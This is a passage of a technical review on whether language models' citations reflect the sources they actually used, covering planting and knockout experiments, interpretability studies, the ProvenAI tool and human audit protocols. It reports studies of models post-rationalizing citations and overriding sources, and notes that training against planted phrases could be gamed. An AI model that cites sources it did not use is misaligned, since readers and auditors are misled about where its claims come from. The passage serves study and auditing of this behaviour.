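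Counting only citations for the sentence that supplied the phrase gave attributable rates between 10.6% and 19.7%. Only RAGTruth, at 10.6%, had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also counted citations for the particular phrase, so this correction doesn't refute their 55% figure.

Qwen2.5-7B's 14% on Natural Questions is still far below Command R+'s 57%. The citation rules probably explain part of the gap. Command R+ cited about three passages per phrase on average, so it could add the altered passage and keep the others. Qwen2.5-7B could cite only one passage per sentence, so it had to drop the original to cite the altered one. The two experiments also used different phrases and treated changed answers differently.

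Khan and Bhuyan summarise their results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. This rate has the same problem as the 57%, because it too measures what happens after someone plants a phrase.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers trained the three search agents with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also made the agents' citations more faithful. They gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' searches, so that differences in search results couldn't affect the comparison.

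The agents showed no improvement over Qwen2.5-7B. Their rates differed from that model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, and the only statistically significant difference was an increase of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. This is to be expected, because the reward is the same whichever passage the agent cites.

The design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. That is about half the starting rate of 14%, so an agent could have cut its rate by a third without the test detecting it. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2, so a halving of the rate is just outside the interval. The RAGTruth results are more precise. The interval for ReSearch excludes a fall of more than 0.7 points from a starting rate of 2.9%.

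Other differences could hide an effect. The agents had learned to search over several turns in their own format, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. The study also lacked a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra training.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the test to the training reward, so that a model loses points whenever its citation follows a planted phrase. This would need no human labels. But they always planted the phrase at the end of a passage, so a model trained this way might learn only to ignore the last few words of each passage.

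### Evidence from inside models

van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of a model that decide whether to cite. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and ran each one twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied pieces of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After each copy, they measured whether the model became more likely to follow its answer with the opening bracket of a citation or with a full stop.

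The decision to cite depended heavily on matching names. When the document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the model's early layers linked "Uganda" in the document to "Uganda" in the question. Copying the internal state at "Uganda" in the question between runs could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both. The state at the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They had reasoned that the decision should depend strongly on that state if the model cites a document because it took the answer from it.

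They could also change the citations while barely affecting the answers. Strengthening by 20% the components they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations. This suggests that citing is at least partly separate from answering. A model that relied only on names would reject P4 as a source for c1 because P4 names the Marlow Bridge, but it would have no basis for choosing P1 over P3, which names the right bridge but doesn't give the opening year.

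The experiment made name matching an unusually good strategy, though, because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects and the name alone was enough to distinguish them from the relevant ones. A harder test would have used a document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces its answer, so they can't establish how much the two processes overlap. They studied one small model, mostly with one document at a time.

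*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that models keep some record of where an answer came from. The researchers tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on simple facts. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question and was then asked to report whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge. Between the answer and the report, the researchers edited the internal state the model had stored while reading and answering.

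Removing or replacing the stored document never changed a report, so the models weren't going back to the document to check. The researchers then replaced the stored state for the question and answer with the state from another run that had the same question and answer but a different document. Every report changed to match the other run. The models were therefore relying on something left over from answering, not just searching for matching words afterwards.

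That record may not be accurate. When a document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the models reported the document as their source, although they could have recalled the fact without it. The record might reflect only that a supporting document was present. Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such reports are reliable, and they analysed only cases where the model first gave the expected answer and report. The link that van Dort and Heuss found at the word "Uganda" could even be part of the same record, since it is also in the stored state of the question, but nobody has tested this.

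### Memory and correct citations

*FACTUM* reports that two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, showed more signs of using memory when they cited correctly than when they cited incorrectly. The models wrote long reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger model judged whether each cited document supported its sentence. In both models, the feed-forward layers, which are thought to store facts from training, changed the model's internal state more when it was writing the number of a correct citation. If relying on memory caused bad citations, we would expect the opposite.

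The researchers suggest that models use memory to confirm what they read. A model that already knows the standard dose of a drug may find it easier to recognise the document that gives the right dose. On this view, the problem is that models coordinate reading and remembering poorly, and relying less on memory might make citations worse.

But their labels record only whether a citation is correct, and a correct citation can still be unfaithful. A model that knows a fact will tend to state it accurately, and an accurate statement is easier to match with a supporting passage. Relying on memory could therefore make a citation more likely to be correct but less likely to be faithful. The finding is also a correlation, and the size of a layer's effect measures memory use only indirectly. Still, the finding is evidence against treating every sign of memory use as a warning that the citation is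 wrong.

### What following a planted phrase proves

Suppose a model reads P1, takes the opening year from it and writes c1. It then looks for a passage with similar words and cites P1. That citation is faithful. If a researcher plants "opened in 1931" in P4, the same model might cite P4. The test would count this as post-rationalization even though the claim came from P1.

The experiment shows that surface wording can affect which passage a model cites, but not that the model ignored the passage it originally cited. It can also miss post-rationalization, because a model might write c1 from memory and then read carefully enough to choose P1 over the altered passage.

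Wallat and colleagues acknowledge a related assumption, that adding text doesn't change how the model produces its answer. Khan and Bhuyan also note that the model may have been following its instructions, though clumsily, when it cited the altered passage. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contained some of the claim's words after the planting. They didn't check by hand how often this happened.

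Changing a fact in the passages is a more direct test of where a claim came from. When Abbas and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, the same model that Khan and Bhuyan used, 91.8% of the claims they could classify followed the altered passages. The two studies used different questions, so their results can't be combined, but a model that usually takes its facts from the passages can evidently still cite the wrong one.

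This test also has a weakness, because a model may reject a false date for being implausible. Abbas and colleagues traced 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims to memory when they moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. They therefore describe the result as a measure of resistance to contradicting evidence. A model that rejects an altered passage might still have used the original.

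### Tests on newer models

The models in the planting, editing and patching experiments are small, old or both. Command R+, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024, and the largest model Abbas and colleagues tested has 14 billion parameters. The planting and editing tests need only the text of the answers, so researchers could run them on the leading commercial models.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) reports the closest test on recent leading models. Michaels and Johnson gave GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking scientific questions with ten documents each. The models scored 0.417 and 0.528, respectively, on "citation faithfulness", and the paper concludes that they answered mostly from memory.

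The organisers' score can't establish whether models use the sources they cite. It measures correctness, as the share of claims that one language model judged the cited documents to support. An unsupported claim might come from memory, but it might also be a misreading, an invention or a mistake by the judge. The test covered only 47 questions. By the organisers' measure, 90% of the documents GPT-5.5 cited and all of those Claude cited were on the list of relevant ones, so the models were at least choosing sensible sources.

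Recent models sometimes override a source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that when documents conflicted with Claude Sonnet's own position, the model reported them as written in only 66.7% of cases. When asked to reason step by step, it often treated such documents as parody or thought experiments. By contrast, the recent models Luo and colleagues tested usually adopted the document's answer. Neither study tested citations.

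It is hard to predict how a larger model would do. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of claims traced to memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, perhaps because larger models store more facts. But the largest also flagged the false facts far more often. About a quarter of its answers gave the altered value, added the remembered one and warned that the source seemed wrong. A model that can detect altered facts might also detect four stray words at the end of a passage.

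### Whether a correct citation is enough

For a reader who only wants to verify a fact, a correct citation seems to be enough, whether or not the model used the passage. People also often cite sources they didn't use. Historians often write a date from memory and find a source for the footnote later, which isn't usually considered dishonest if the source is good.

Khan and Bhuyan reply that post-rationalization defeats a careful reader's check, because the reader opens the cited passage and finds the claim's words there. In their own example, though, a careful reader who opened the cartoon summary would find "Heath Ledger plays the" added at the end and nothing about *The Dark Knight*. The citation is incorrect, and a good support check should reject it. Planting experiments mostly produce citations of this kind, so they are better evidence that word matching can lead to wrong citations than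 that readers miss something when a citation is correct.

Faithfulness matters more when the sources change. Suppose the publishers of P1 and P2 discover that the bridge opened in 1934 and correct both pages. A model that takes the year from the passages will now give the right date, but one that relies on memory will still write 1931 and may still cite P1. Abbas and colleagues created this situation by altering the passages. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original value for 35 claims and cited a passage for each, although none of the cited passages still contained that value.

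A support check should catch these citations, because the passages now contradict the claims. But the four small checkers that Abbas and colleagues tried did little better than chance at telling claims from memory apart from claims based on the passages. This mainly shows that these checkers miss altered numbers. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to post-rationalized citations agreeing with their claims, but in their experiment the passages disagreed. Anyone who evaluates citations by correctness alone therefore depends on the checker's accuracy.

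Faithfulness matters most when a citation is supposed to explain a decision. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) had seven open models decide legal questions and name the authority behind each verdict. The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of responses. The researchers then swapped the authority and kept the facts of each case the same. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, between 30% and 77% of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the pair of authorities.

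An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts can breach two articles of a treaty. The models also had no retrieved passages to cite. But a person who loses a case wants to know why, and they can't learn that from an accurate quotation of a law that didn't affect the decision.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model leave out the citation, or name its own memory as the source, when a claim didn't come from the passages. This requires detecting such claims. Abbas and colleagues tested detectors on six models, and at most 45% of the best detector's flags were right on any of them. A reader who trusted the flags would therefore doubt more good citations than bad ones.

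## Combining matching, knockouts and citations

For any claim and passage, an auditor can ask whether the passage supports the claim, whether it influenced the claim, and whether the model cited it. The three yes-or-no answers give eight possible combinations.

In the table below, a passage "supports" a claim if it belongs to at least one minimal support set. P3 therefore supports c3, although c3 also needs P2. A passage "influenced" a claim if removing the passage made the claim clearly less likely.

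| Supports | Influenced | Cited | Likely reading | What an auditor should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Faithful citation | Accept it, and check that the answer cites the rest of the support set |
| Yes | Yes | No | Missing citation | Add the citation |
| Yes | No | Yes | Post-rationalized citation, or a fact the model also had from another passage or from memory | Keep it for readers, and remove all copies of the fact together before calling it unfaithful |
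| Yes | No | No | Spare source | Cite it if the claim's citations are incomplete |
| No | Yes | Yes | Misread source | Correct the claim, or cite a passage that supports it |
| No | Yes | No | Hidden influence, such as a distraction or a planted instruction | Read the passage and look for misleading text |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong citation | Delete it and search for a real source |
| No | No | No | Irrelevant passage | Nothing |

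The "no" entries for influence are the least reliable, because spare copies and memorized facts can hide a passage's effect.

### The combinations in the Harlow Bridge answer

The next table applies these readings to eight pairs from the original answer. The influence results are invented. We assume that removing an unrelated passage changes the log-probability by up to 0.05, so we count only drops of 0.10 or more as influence.

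| Claim | Passage | Supports | Drop in log-probability (invented) | Cited | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | P1 | Yes | 0.00 | Yes | Post-rationalized, or another copy exists |
| c1 | P2 | Yes | 0.02 | No | Spare source |
| c2 | P2 | Yes | 0.40 | No | Missing citation |
| c2 | P4 | No | 0.30 | Yes | Misread source |
| c3 | P2 | Yes | 0.00 | No | Spare source |
| c3 | P3 | Yes | 1.90 | Yes | Faithful citation |
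| c4 | P1 | No | 0.01 | No | Irrelevant passage |
| c4 | P3 | No | 0.60 | No | Hidden influence |

For c2, the auditor should replace [4] with [2]. If removing P4 had made no difference, [4] would be a wrong citation rather than a misread source. Readers would need the same correction either way, but a developer would look for different faults. A misread source suggests that the model confuses bridges with similar names, while a wrong citation suggests a fault in how it chooses citations.

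P3 made c4 more likely, perhaps because a model given text about approved repairs tends to add that they were completed. Citing P3 for c4 would be a mistake, because P3 doesn't include a completion date.

The reading for c1 and P1 needs a second test. Removing P1 and P2 together lowers the log-probability of c1 by 1.50, so c1 depends on at least one of them. The auditor therefore has no grounds for calling [1] unfaithful.

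c3 has no support without the closing date in P2, so the reading that P2 is spare is wrong. The knockout did not detect this because "2019" already appears in the answer before c3. An auditor should therefore require a citation for any passage that belongs to every minimal support set for a claim, whatever the knockout result.

### ProvenAI

*ProvenAI* attempts to measure citations and influence side by side. Its system answers HotpotQA questions from ten retrieved documents and cites at most two of them.

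Its citation score compares the titles of the cited documents with the titles the benchmark lists as evidence. Two titles match if the words they share make up at least 34% of the distinct words in the two titles combined. The system calculates precision and recall from the matches and combines them into an F1 score.

For influence, the system removes one document, answers the question again and compares the two answers:

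- **Influence** = 0.8 × answer change + 0.2 × citation change

The answer change is the share of distinct words across the two answers that appear in only one of them. The citation change is the same calculation for the two lists of citations.

Suppose the model, without P1, writes the same Harlow Bridge answer but cites P2 for c1. The old and new citation lists share two of four passages, so the citation change is 0.5 and P1's influence is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Now suppose that removing P2 instead changes "1931" to "1934" and nothing else. The answers share 26 of 28 distinct words, so the answer change is 0.07 and P2's influence is only 0.06, lower than P1's even though removing P2 made the year wrong and removing P1 changed only a citation.

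The formula also favours cited documents. A model can't cite a document that isn't there, so removing a cited one always changes the list of citations, even if the answer stays the same.

The system then gives each document one of four labels:

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

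These labels don't show whether a passage supports the claim. In the invented results above, P3 for c3 and P4 for c2 would both count as "used" if both met the threshold, although only P3 supports its claim. The name "hallucinated citation" is also misleading, because the document exists and may fully support the answer.

A Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters answered 53.5% of 7,405 questions correctly and had an average citation score of 71.6%. The citation score is based only on titles and doesn't measure whether the sources support the answers. A larger model might give quite different results.

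The researchers turned off the knockouts for this run because each question would have needed 11 model runs instead of one, or about 81,000 in total. Their results table lists the average influence as 0.0000 and labels the run as one without knockouts.

The only influence results are for one question, whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and got a perfect citation score. But the system labelled one of the two cited documents "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". Of the eight uncited documents, it labelled seven "uncited influential" and one "low influence". The researchers suggest that passages about other American filmmakers may have reinforced the answer.

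The labels depend heavily on the threshold, which is the median influence for that question or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. A median threshold marks about half of the documents as influential, however strong or weak their effects are. Here eight of the ten documents reached the threshold, which can happen only if several tied at the median.

The average influence in this example was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. Even the lowest of the ten scores must therefore have been at least 0.65, so the answers with and without the "hallucinated citation" shared fewer than half of their words. When almost any removal changes the answer this much, the most likely explanation is that a small model's wording is unstable. The study needed a control, such as removing an unrelated document, to measure how much the wording changes anyway.

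The rule that Trinh and colleagues used to label passages has a similar weakness. It counts a passage as evidence if it has at least an equal share of the total positive effect, which is a tenth when there are ten passages. At least one passage therefore qualifies whenever any effect is positive, even if all the effects are tiny.

### Checking claims against the passages that influenced them

Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined influence and support in a different way. If the passages that most influenced a claim don't support it, the claim may well be false. They tested this idea on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions:

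1. Llama-3-8B answers a question from the full context.
2. ContextCite ranks the sentences of the context by their influence on the answer, using 256 model runs.
3. The model rewrites the question and its answer as one statement.
4. The same model reads only the top-ranked text and judges whether it can conclude that the statement is correct. Its probability of answering "yes" is the verification score.

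The researchers measured how well these scores separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For comparison, the model also checked its answers against the full context.

On HotpotQA, the checker saw each short document that contained a top-ranked sentence in full. Using only the document containing the highest-ranked sentence improved the result by 5.0%, while using the documents containing the top 16 sentences improved it by 1.2%. On Natural Questions, the top eight sentences worked best, improving the result by 4.8%, while the top 128 did 0.4% worse than the full context. Verification was still far from reliable, scoring at most about 0.67 on HotpotQA and 0.75 on Natural Questions.

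The gain may come from having less text to check rather than from selecting sentences by influence, since checking a statement against a few sentences is easier than checking it against a long article. Comparing ContextCite's choices with sentences from an embedding search would have tested this, but the experiment compared them only with the full context.

The method will probably also work poorly for facts the model has memorized. No sentence then has much influence on the answer, so the top-ranked sentences may be irrelevant to it, and the checker could reject a true statement whose evidence is elsewhere in the context.

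### A staged procedure

An auditor rarely needs every test for every claim. A practical order is to start with the cheap tests and use their results to decide where the expensive ones are worthwhile:

1. **Match every claim.** An embedding search ranks the passages by similarity to each claim and keeps the five closest.
2. **Check support.** A support checker judges the passages cited for the claim together, then each of the five candidates separately. If nothing supports the claim, the checker reads the whole context, in case the evidence is spread over several passages or the search missed it.
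3. **Choose claims for knockouts.** These are claims whose citations and support disagree, and claims where a mistake would be serious, such as the dose of a drug.
4. **Remove groups first.** For each chosen claim, the auditor removes all the passages that support it together, then all its cited passages, then the main candidates one by one. Removing an unrelated passage gives the level of noise.
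5. **Change the fact.** If removing the whole group has little effect and the stakes are high, the auditor changes the fact in every copy and sees whether the answer follows.

For c1, the fourth step removes P1 and P2 together before testing either alone, which avoids the false result in the earlier table. For c2, the second step shows that P2 supports the claim and P4 doesn't, so the auditor can correct the citation without a knockout, which would only add an explanation of the mistake.

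By design, the procedure misses some unfaithful citations. If a model writes a low-stakes claim from memory and attaches a passage that supports it, the citation and support agree, so nobody runs a knockout. To estimate how often this happens, an audit should also include knockouts on a random sample of the claims that the procedure would otherwise skip.

The support checker shouldn't be shown which passages the model cited, because it may judge them too leniently. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how AI search agents choose their citations, hides the citations, titles and web addresses from its checker. The checker must also quote from every passage it judges to give full or partial support. Hiding titles can make a passage harder to judge, because a reader sometimes needs the title to know what "it" refers to.

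In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested a staged search for a small part of a text that is enough to reproduce the model's answer. Their program, BLIP, splits the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by similarity to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives an equivalent answer, and switches to a binary search if this takes too long. It then deletes sentences one, two, four and more at a time, as long as the model still gives an equivalent answer.

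On five collections of documents, the search cost between 1.1 and 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. Removing one sentence at a time cost over 100 times as much on a collection of scientific papers. On average, BLIP kept between 3% and 11% of the original text, and the kept text always reproduced the answer because the program tests for this before it stops. When the researchers asked three models from 2024 to list the sentences behind their answers, those sentences reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases.

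An excerpt can lead a model to reproduce an answer without supporting that answer, though. In one example, the question is when a scientific paper came out. One of the excerpts BLIP finds is an entry in the paper's reference list, which gives the right year but for a different paper. Lin and colleagues therefore have BLIP find several excerpts and let a person make the final judgement. A model that has memorized the answer might also reproduce it when given an irrelevant excerpt or no text at all.

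### How many model calls it takes

Suppose an answer has 20 claims and the context has 50 passages. A call is one run of a model, either to check support or to score the answer after a removal. The estimate makes these assumptions:

- Each passage has 200 tokens, and the text of the question, answer and instructions is short enough to ignore.
- The model returns token probabilities, so one run scores all 20 claims, as in ContextCite.
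- Full testing covers every passage and every pair of passages, for both support and influence.
- In selective testing, every claim has one citation. Four claims get no support from a single passage, and two of those turn out to need a pair. Six claims go on to knockouts, with six removals each.

| Test | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| **Full testing** | | |
| Support from each passage | 20 × 50 = 1,000 | 0.2 million |
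| Support from each pair | 20 × 1,225 = 24,500 | 9.8 million |
| Full context, then each passage removed | 1 + 50 = 51 | 0.5 million |
| Each pair removed | 1,225 | 11.8 million |
| *Total* | *26,776* | *22.3 million* |
| **Selective testing** | | |
| Support from the cited passages | 20 | 0.004 million |
| Support from the five closest passages | 20 × 5 = 100 | 0.02 million |
| Support from the whole context | 4 | 0.04 million |
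| Finding the two pairs | 2 × 13 = 26 | up to 0.26 million |
| Full context, then removals for six claims | 1 + 6 × 6 = 37 | up to 0.37 million |
| *Total* | *187* | *up to 0.7 million* |

Selective testing uses less than 1% of the calls and about 3% of the tokens. The embedding search adds 1,000 comparisons between lists of numbers, which take a fraction of a second.

The 13 calls for finding a pair come from a binary search. The program puts the passages in order and finds the shortest run from the start that supports the claim. For c3 this is P1 to P3, so P3 must belong to the set. The program then keeps P3 and searches the earlier passages the same way, which gives P2. With 50 passages, each of the two searches takes up to six checks, and a last check confirms that the pair is enough.

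Most of the saving in model runs comes from not testing every pair. Single knockouts need only 51 runs to cover all 20 claims, and ContextCite would need only 32. An auditor who has token probabilities might therefore run ContextCite on the whole answer and use targeted removals only for groups of redundant passages.

Selecting claims matters more when the model returns only text. If the auditor generates ten answers for each condition, selective testing needs 370 answers and full testing needs 12,760. A checker must then look for the relevant claims in each answer.

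For very long contexts, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, have a way to estimate every leave-one-out score without a run for each passage. Their program partly hides random combinations of passages and measures how the model's output begins to change. They prove that the number of runs depends on the accuracy required and not on the number of passages:

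- **Runs needed** ∝ √(ln(1/ε)) ÷ ε, where ε is the allowed error

Halving the error therefore slightly more than doubles the number of runs needed. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee holds only if the output changes smoothly as the program hides more of the context, a condition they found plausible in tests on Llama-3.2-1B.

The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it won't work on most commercial models. With 50 passages it would probably save little. It also estimates leave-one-out scores, so even perfect estimates would give P1 and P2 almost no credit for c1.

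### Why the signals should stay separate

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a system that would write group statements from the opinions of many participants. It would trace each clause to participants' contributions by similarity, knockouts and any explicit references, then combine the results into one confidence score. A participant might read that two contributions probably influenced a clause, with a confidence of 0.78. Zaghouani estimates that the knockouts would add 50% to 60% to the cost of tracing by similarity alone, but nobody has built the system yet.

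The confidence would depend on how far similarity and knockouts agree. But disagreement between them is often the most useful result. Suppose we give each pair in the Harlow Bridge answer one point for support, one for influence and one for citation, and take the average:

| Pair | Support | Influence | Citation | Average | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 and P1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | Remove P1 and P2 together |
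| c2 and P2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | Add the citation |
| c2 and P4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | Delete the citation |

All three pairs get the same score, but each needs a different fix. Unequal weights, such as 4, 2 and 1, would give each of the eight combinations a different total, but readers would have to work back from the total to the three results. It is simpler to report the three results directly. Ozturk and Aydiner object to scoring a whole answer with one number because an organization can't tell from it what to fix.

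Some uses, such as rewarding a model during training, need a single number. The developer can choose weights for that purpose and store the separate results alongside the total. A reader who only wants to verify a claim would give influence no weight.

Selective testing also creates a problem for averages, because 14 of the 20 claims never get a knockout. Counting their influence as zero would lower their scores just because nobody tested them. The record format that Ozturk and Aydiner propose requires a blank and a reason for any missing measurement. The zero in the results table of *ProvenAI* would break that rule. A human reader can see from the label that the knockouts were off, but a program that read only the number could treat every document as having no influence.

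## How people audit attributions

Automatic citation checks depend on human judgement because researchers test them against labels that people assigned. People also have to read a sample of a product's citations to find out how often they support its claims. The results depend on what the judges see, which claims they are given and how much they agree.

### The two-stage AIS protocol

This report defines support using the "According to" test from Rashkin and colleagues. They also designed a procedure for applying the test, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in which each judgement has two stages.

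The judge first sees the model's output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and says whether all of the output is clear. If it isn't, the judgement ends there. If it is, the judge then sees the source and says whether it supports everything in the output. A changed detail or misleading wording is enough for a "no".

Judges don't see the source at first because people tend to fill gaps in what they read from whatever is in front of them. A judge who saw P4 next to a version of c2 that didn't name the bridge could take the name from P4 and accept the wrong source.

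Nine full-time annotators rated the items. Five rated each one, and the majority rating stood. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, the annotators had to write down a reason for every rating, which showed the researchers where annotators had misunderstood the instructions. Judging an answer in a conversation took 375 seconds on average during the pilot, 137 at the start of the main work and 73 by the end. Judging a news summary still took 264 seconds at the end.

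The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed. The figures in brackets are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Is it clear? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 80% (0.46) | 89% (0.69) |
| Answers in conversations | 96% (0.91) | 89% (0.76) |
| Chat about Wikipedia topics | 93% (0.60) | 88% (0.79) |
| Descriptions of tables | 95% (0.84) | 92% (0.74) |

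Agreement with experts was lower. The experts were two of the researchers, who judged 50 news summaries and 50 conversational answers and agreed on a verdict for each. Individual annotators matched their verdicts on support 86% of the time for summaries (alpha 0.61) and 78% of the time for conversational answers (alpha 0.54). Agreement on whether the summaries were clear was no better than chance. The experts were usually stricter. For example, one answer said that John Mayer created a charity fund, but the matching sentence in the source named the founder only as "mayer". The annotators accepted this and the experts did not. People who trained together can therefore agree with each other and still share a tendency to be lenient.

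Rashkin and colleagues also included answers from models that had never seen the source. The annotators found support for 22% to 25% of these, compared with 87% to 88% of the answers from models that had read it. Any audit can copy this control. If annotators accept most of the answers written without the source, they are probably not reading closely.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can look high simply because most items deserve the same grade. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, corrects for this:

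- **κ** = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would match if each assigned grades at random in their usual proportions. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports that an automatic judge matched human assessors on 86.7% of labels, but that kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 73%.

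Agreement between auditors also depends on the number of grades. Yeginbergen and colleagues had two team members and GPT-5.4 score the same 50 citations from 1 to 5. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, such as 1 and 2, which both meant that the citation gave no support. Merging such scores raises agreement without improving anyone's judgment, so kappas are comparable only between audits that use the same grades.

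### An audit step by step

The following procedure adapts AIS to answers with many claims and citations:

1. **Fix the claim unit.** Before drawing a sample, the auditor writes down how to split answers and which words each citation covers. The Harlow Bridge answer has four claims if the unit is the clause and one if it is the sentence.
2. **Draw two samples.** The auditor picks answers at random, then samples the claims with citations separately from the claims without them.
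3. **Show the claim without its source.** The judge sees the question and the rest of the answer, and marks any claim whose meaning is unclear.
4. **Show the source as it stood when the model cited it.** The judge reads the saved text, with enough of the surrounding page to see what it is about.
5. **Grade the support.** The grades are full, partial, none and contradicted. The judge grades all the passages cited for a claim together, since a claim like c3 needs more than one, then each separately.
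6. **Use two judges.** They work alone, without seeing each other's grades or a model's. A third person settles the disagreements, and the auditor reports how often the first two agreed before that.

The saved copy in step 4 matters because web pages change. If the publisher of P1 corrected the opening year to 1934 a week after the model answered, a judge reading the live page would mark c1 as contradicted, although the model had reported its source accurately. An edit can also make a claim look supported when the original page didn't support it. Ozturk and Aydiner treat whether the evidence can be recovered as separate from whether it supports the claim, since a system can cite the right passage in a document that someone later overwrites. An auditor who also wants to know what readers find today can grade the live page separately.

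AIS has no grade for contradiction, so this procedure adds one. Suppose the model had cited a passage that dated the Harlow Bridge's closure to 2018. If the only grades were full, partial and none, one judge might give c2 partial credit because the passage confirms the closure, and another might give none because the year doesn't match. Neither grade would show that the source contradicts the answer.

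Using two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, can work well on a clearly defined task. Chu and colleagues used this arrangement to label the sentences that support or contradict each answer. The third annotator settled 7.3% of the labels. Kappa was 0.87 for finding the evidence and 0.92 for deciding whether it supported or contradicted the answer.

### What a sample of citations leaves out

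An auditor who samples only citations measures citation precision. In the Harlow Bridge answer, this auditor would check [1], [4] and [3] but miss c4, which has no citation and no source.

Here is an invented audit of 1,000 claims, of which 750 have one citation each and 250 have none. Judges find full support for 80% of a sample of the cited claims. They also read 100 of the uncited claims and sort them as follows:

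| Uncited claims | In the sample of 100 | Estimate for all 250 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need no source | 20 | 50 | None |
| Supported by a passage in the context | 50 | 125 | Add the citation |
| No support in the context | 30 | 75 | Delete the claim or find a source |

Assuming every cited claim needed a source, 950 claims needed one. The citations fully support about 600 of them, so recall is 63%, and coverage is 79%. Auditing only the citations would have given a score of 80% and missed about 75 claims that had no support.

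Uncited claims take longer to judge because the judge has to search the whole context for evidence. People also miss evidence, as the FEVER annotators did. It is worth having a support checker list the passages most likely to contain evidence, so that the judge can read them before recording "none".

### How many citations to check

For a random sample of *n* citations, of which a share *p* are correct, the usual 95% margin of error is:

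- **Margin** = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 200 citations and 80% correct, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.055, or about 5.5 percentage points. The true rate is then probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many citations. If two systems each have a separate sample of 200 and a rate near 80%, the margin for the difference between them is nearly 8 points.

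The formula is unreliable when measured accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If all 200 citations were correct, it would give a margin of error of zero, even though the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%.

It also assumes that the citations are independent, but citations from the same answer depend on the same search, the same documents and the same attempt at writing. If the retriever had missed P2, the model could not have cited adequate evidence for either c2 or c3. An auditor therefore learns less from ten citations in one answer than from one citation in each of ten answers.

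Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

- **Design effect** = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of citations checked per answer, and ρ is how strongly the results within an answer are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all right or all wrong). The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. The table assumes 200 citations, 80% correct, and an invented ρ of 0.2.

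| Citations per answer | Answers | Design effect | Equivalent independent citations | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 5.5 points |
| 5 | 40 | 1.8 | 111 | 7.4 points |
| 10 | 20 | 2.8 | 71 | 9.3 points |

An auditor can estimate ρ from the grades, but it is often easier to have a program draw whole answers at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score several thousand times. The middle 95% of these scores gives a range that accounts for the grouping. If the budget allows, checking fewer citations in each of more answers gives a more precise estimate for the same number of grades, although the judges have to read more answers.

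None of these margins accounts for judges' mistakes. If judges wrongly accept one citation in ten, a larger sample will narrow the margins but won't correct the error this causes.

### People and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), research teams submit systems for the same task. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judges on answers from 45 submissions. The judges graded each sentence as having full, partial or no support from its cited passage.

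For 22 topics, NIST's judges graded without seeing GPT-4o's grades. For another 14, they saw GPT-4o's grade and could keep or change it. The kappas and average scores below are calculated from the published counts, with full support worth 1 and partial support worth 0.5.

| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's grades |
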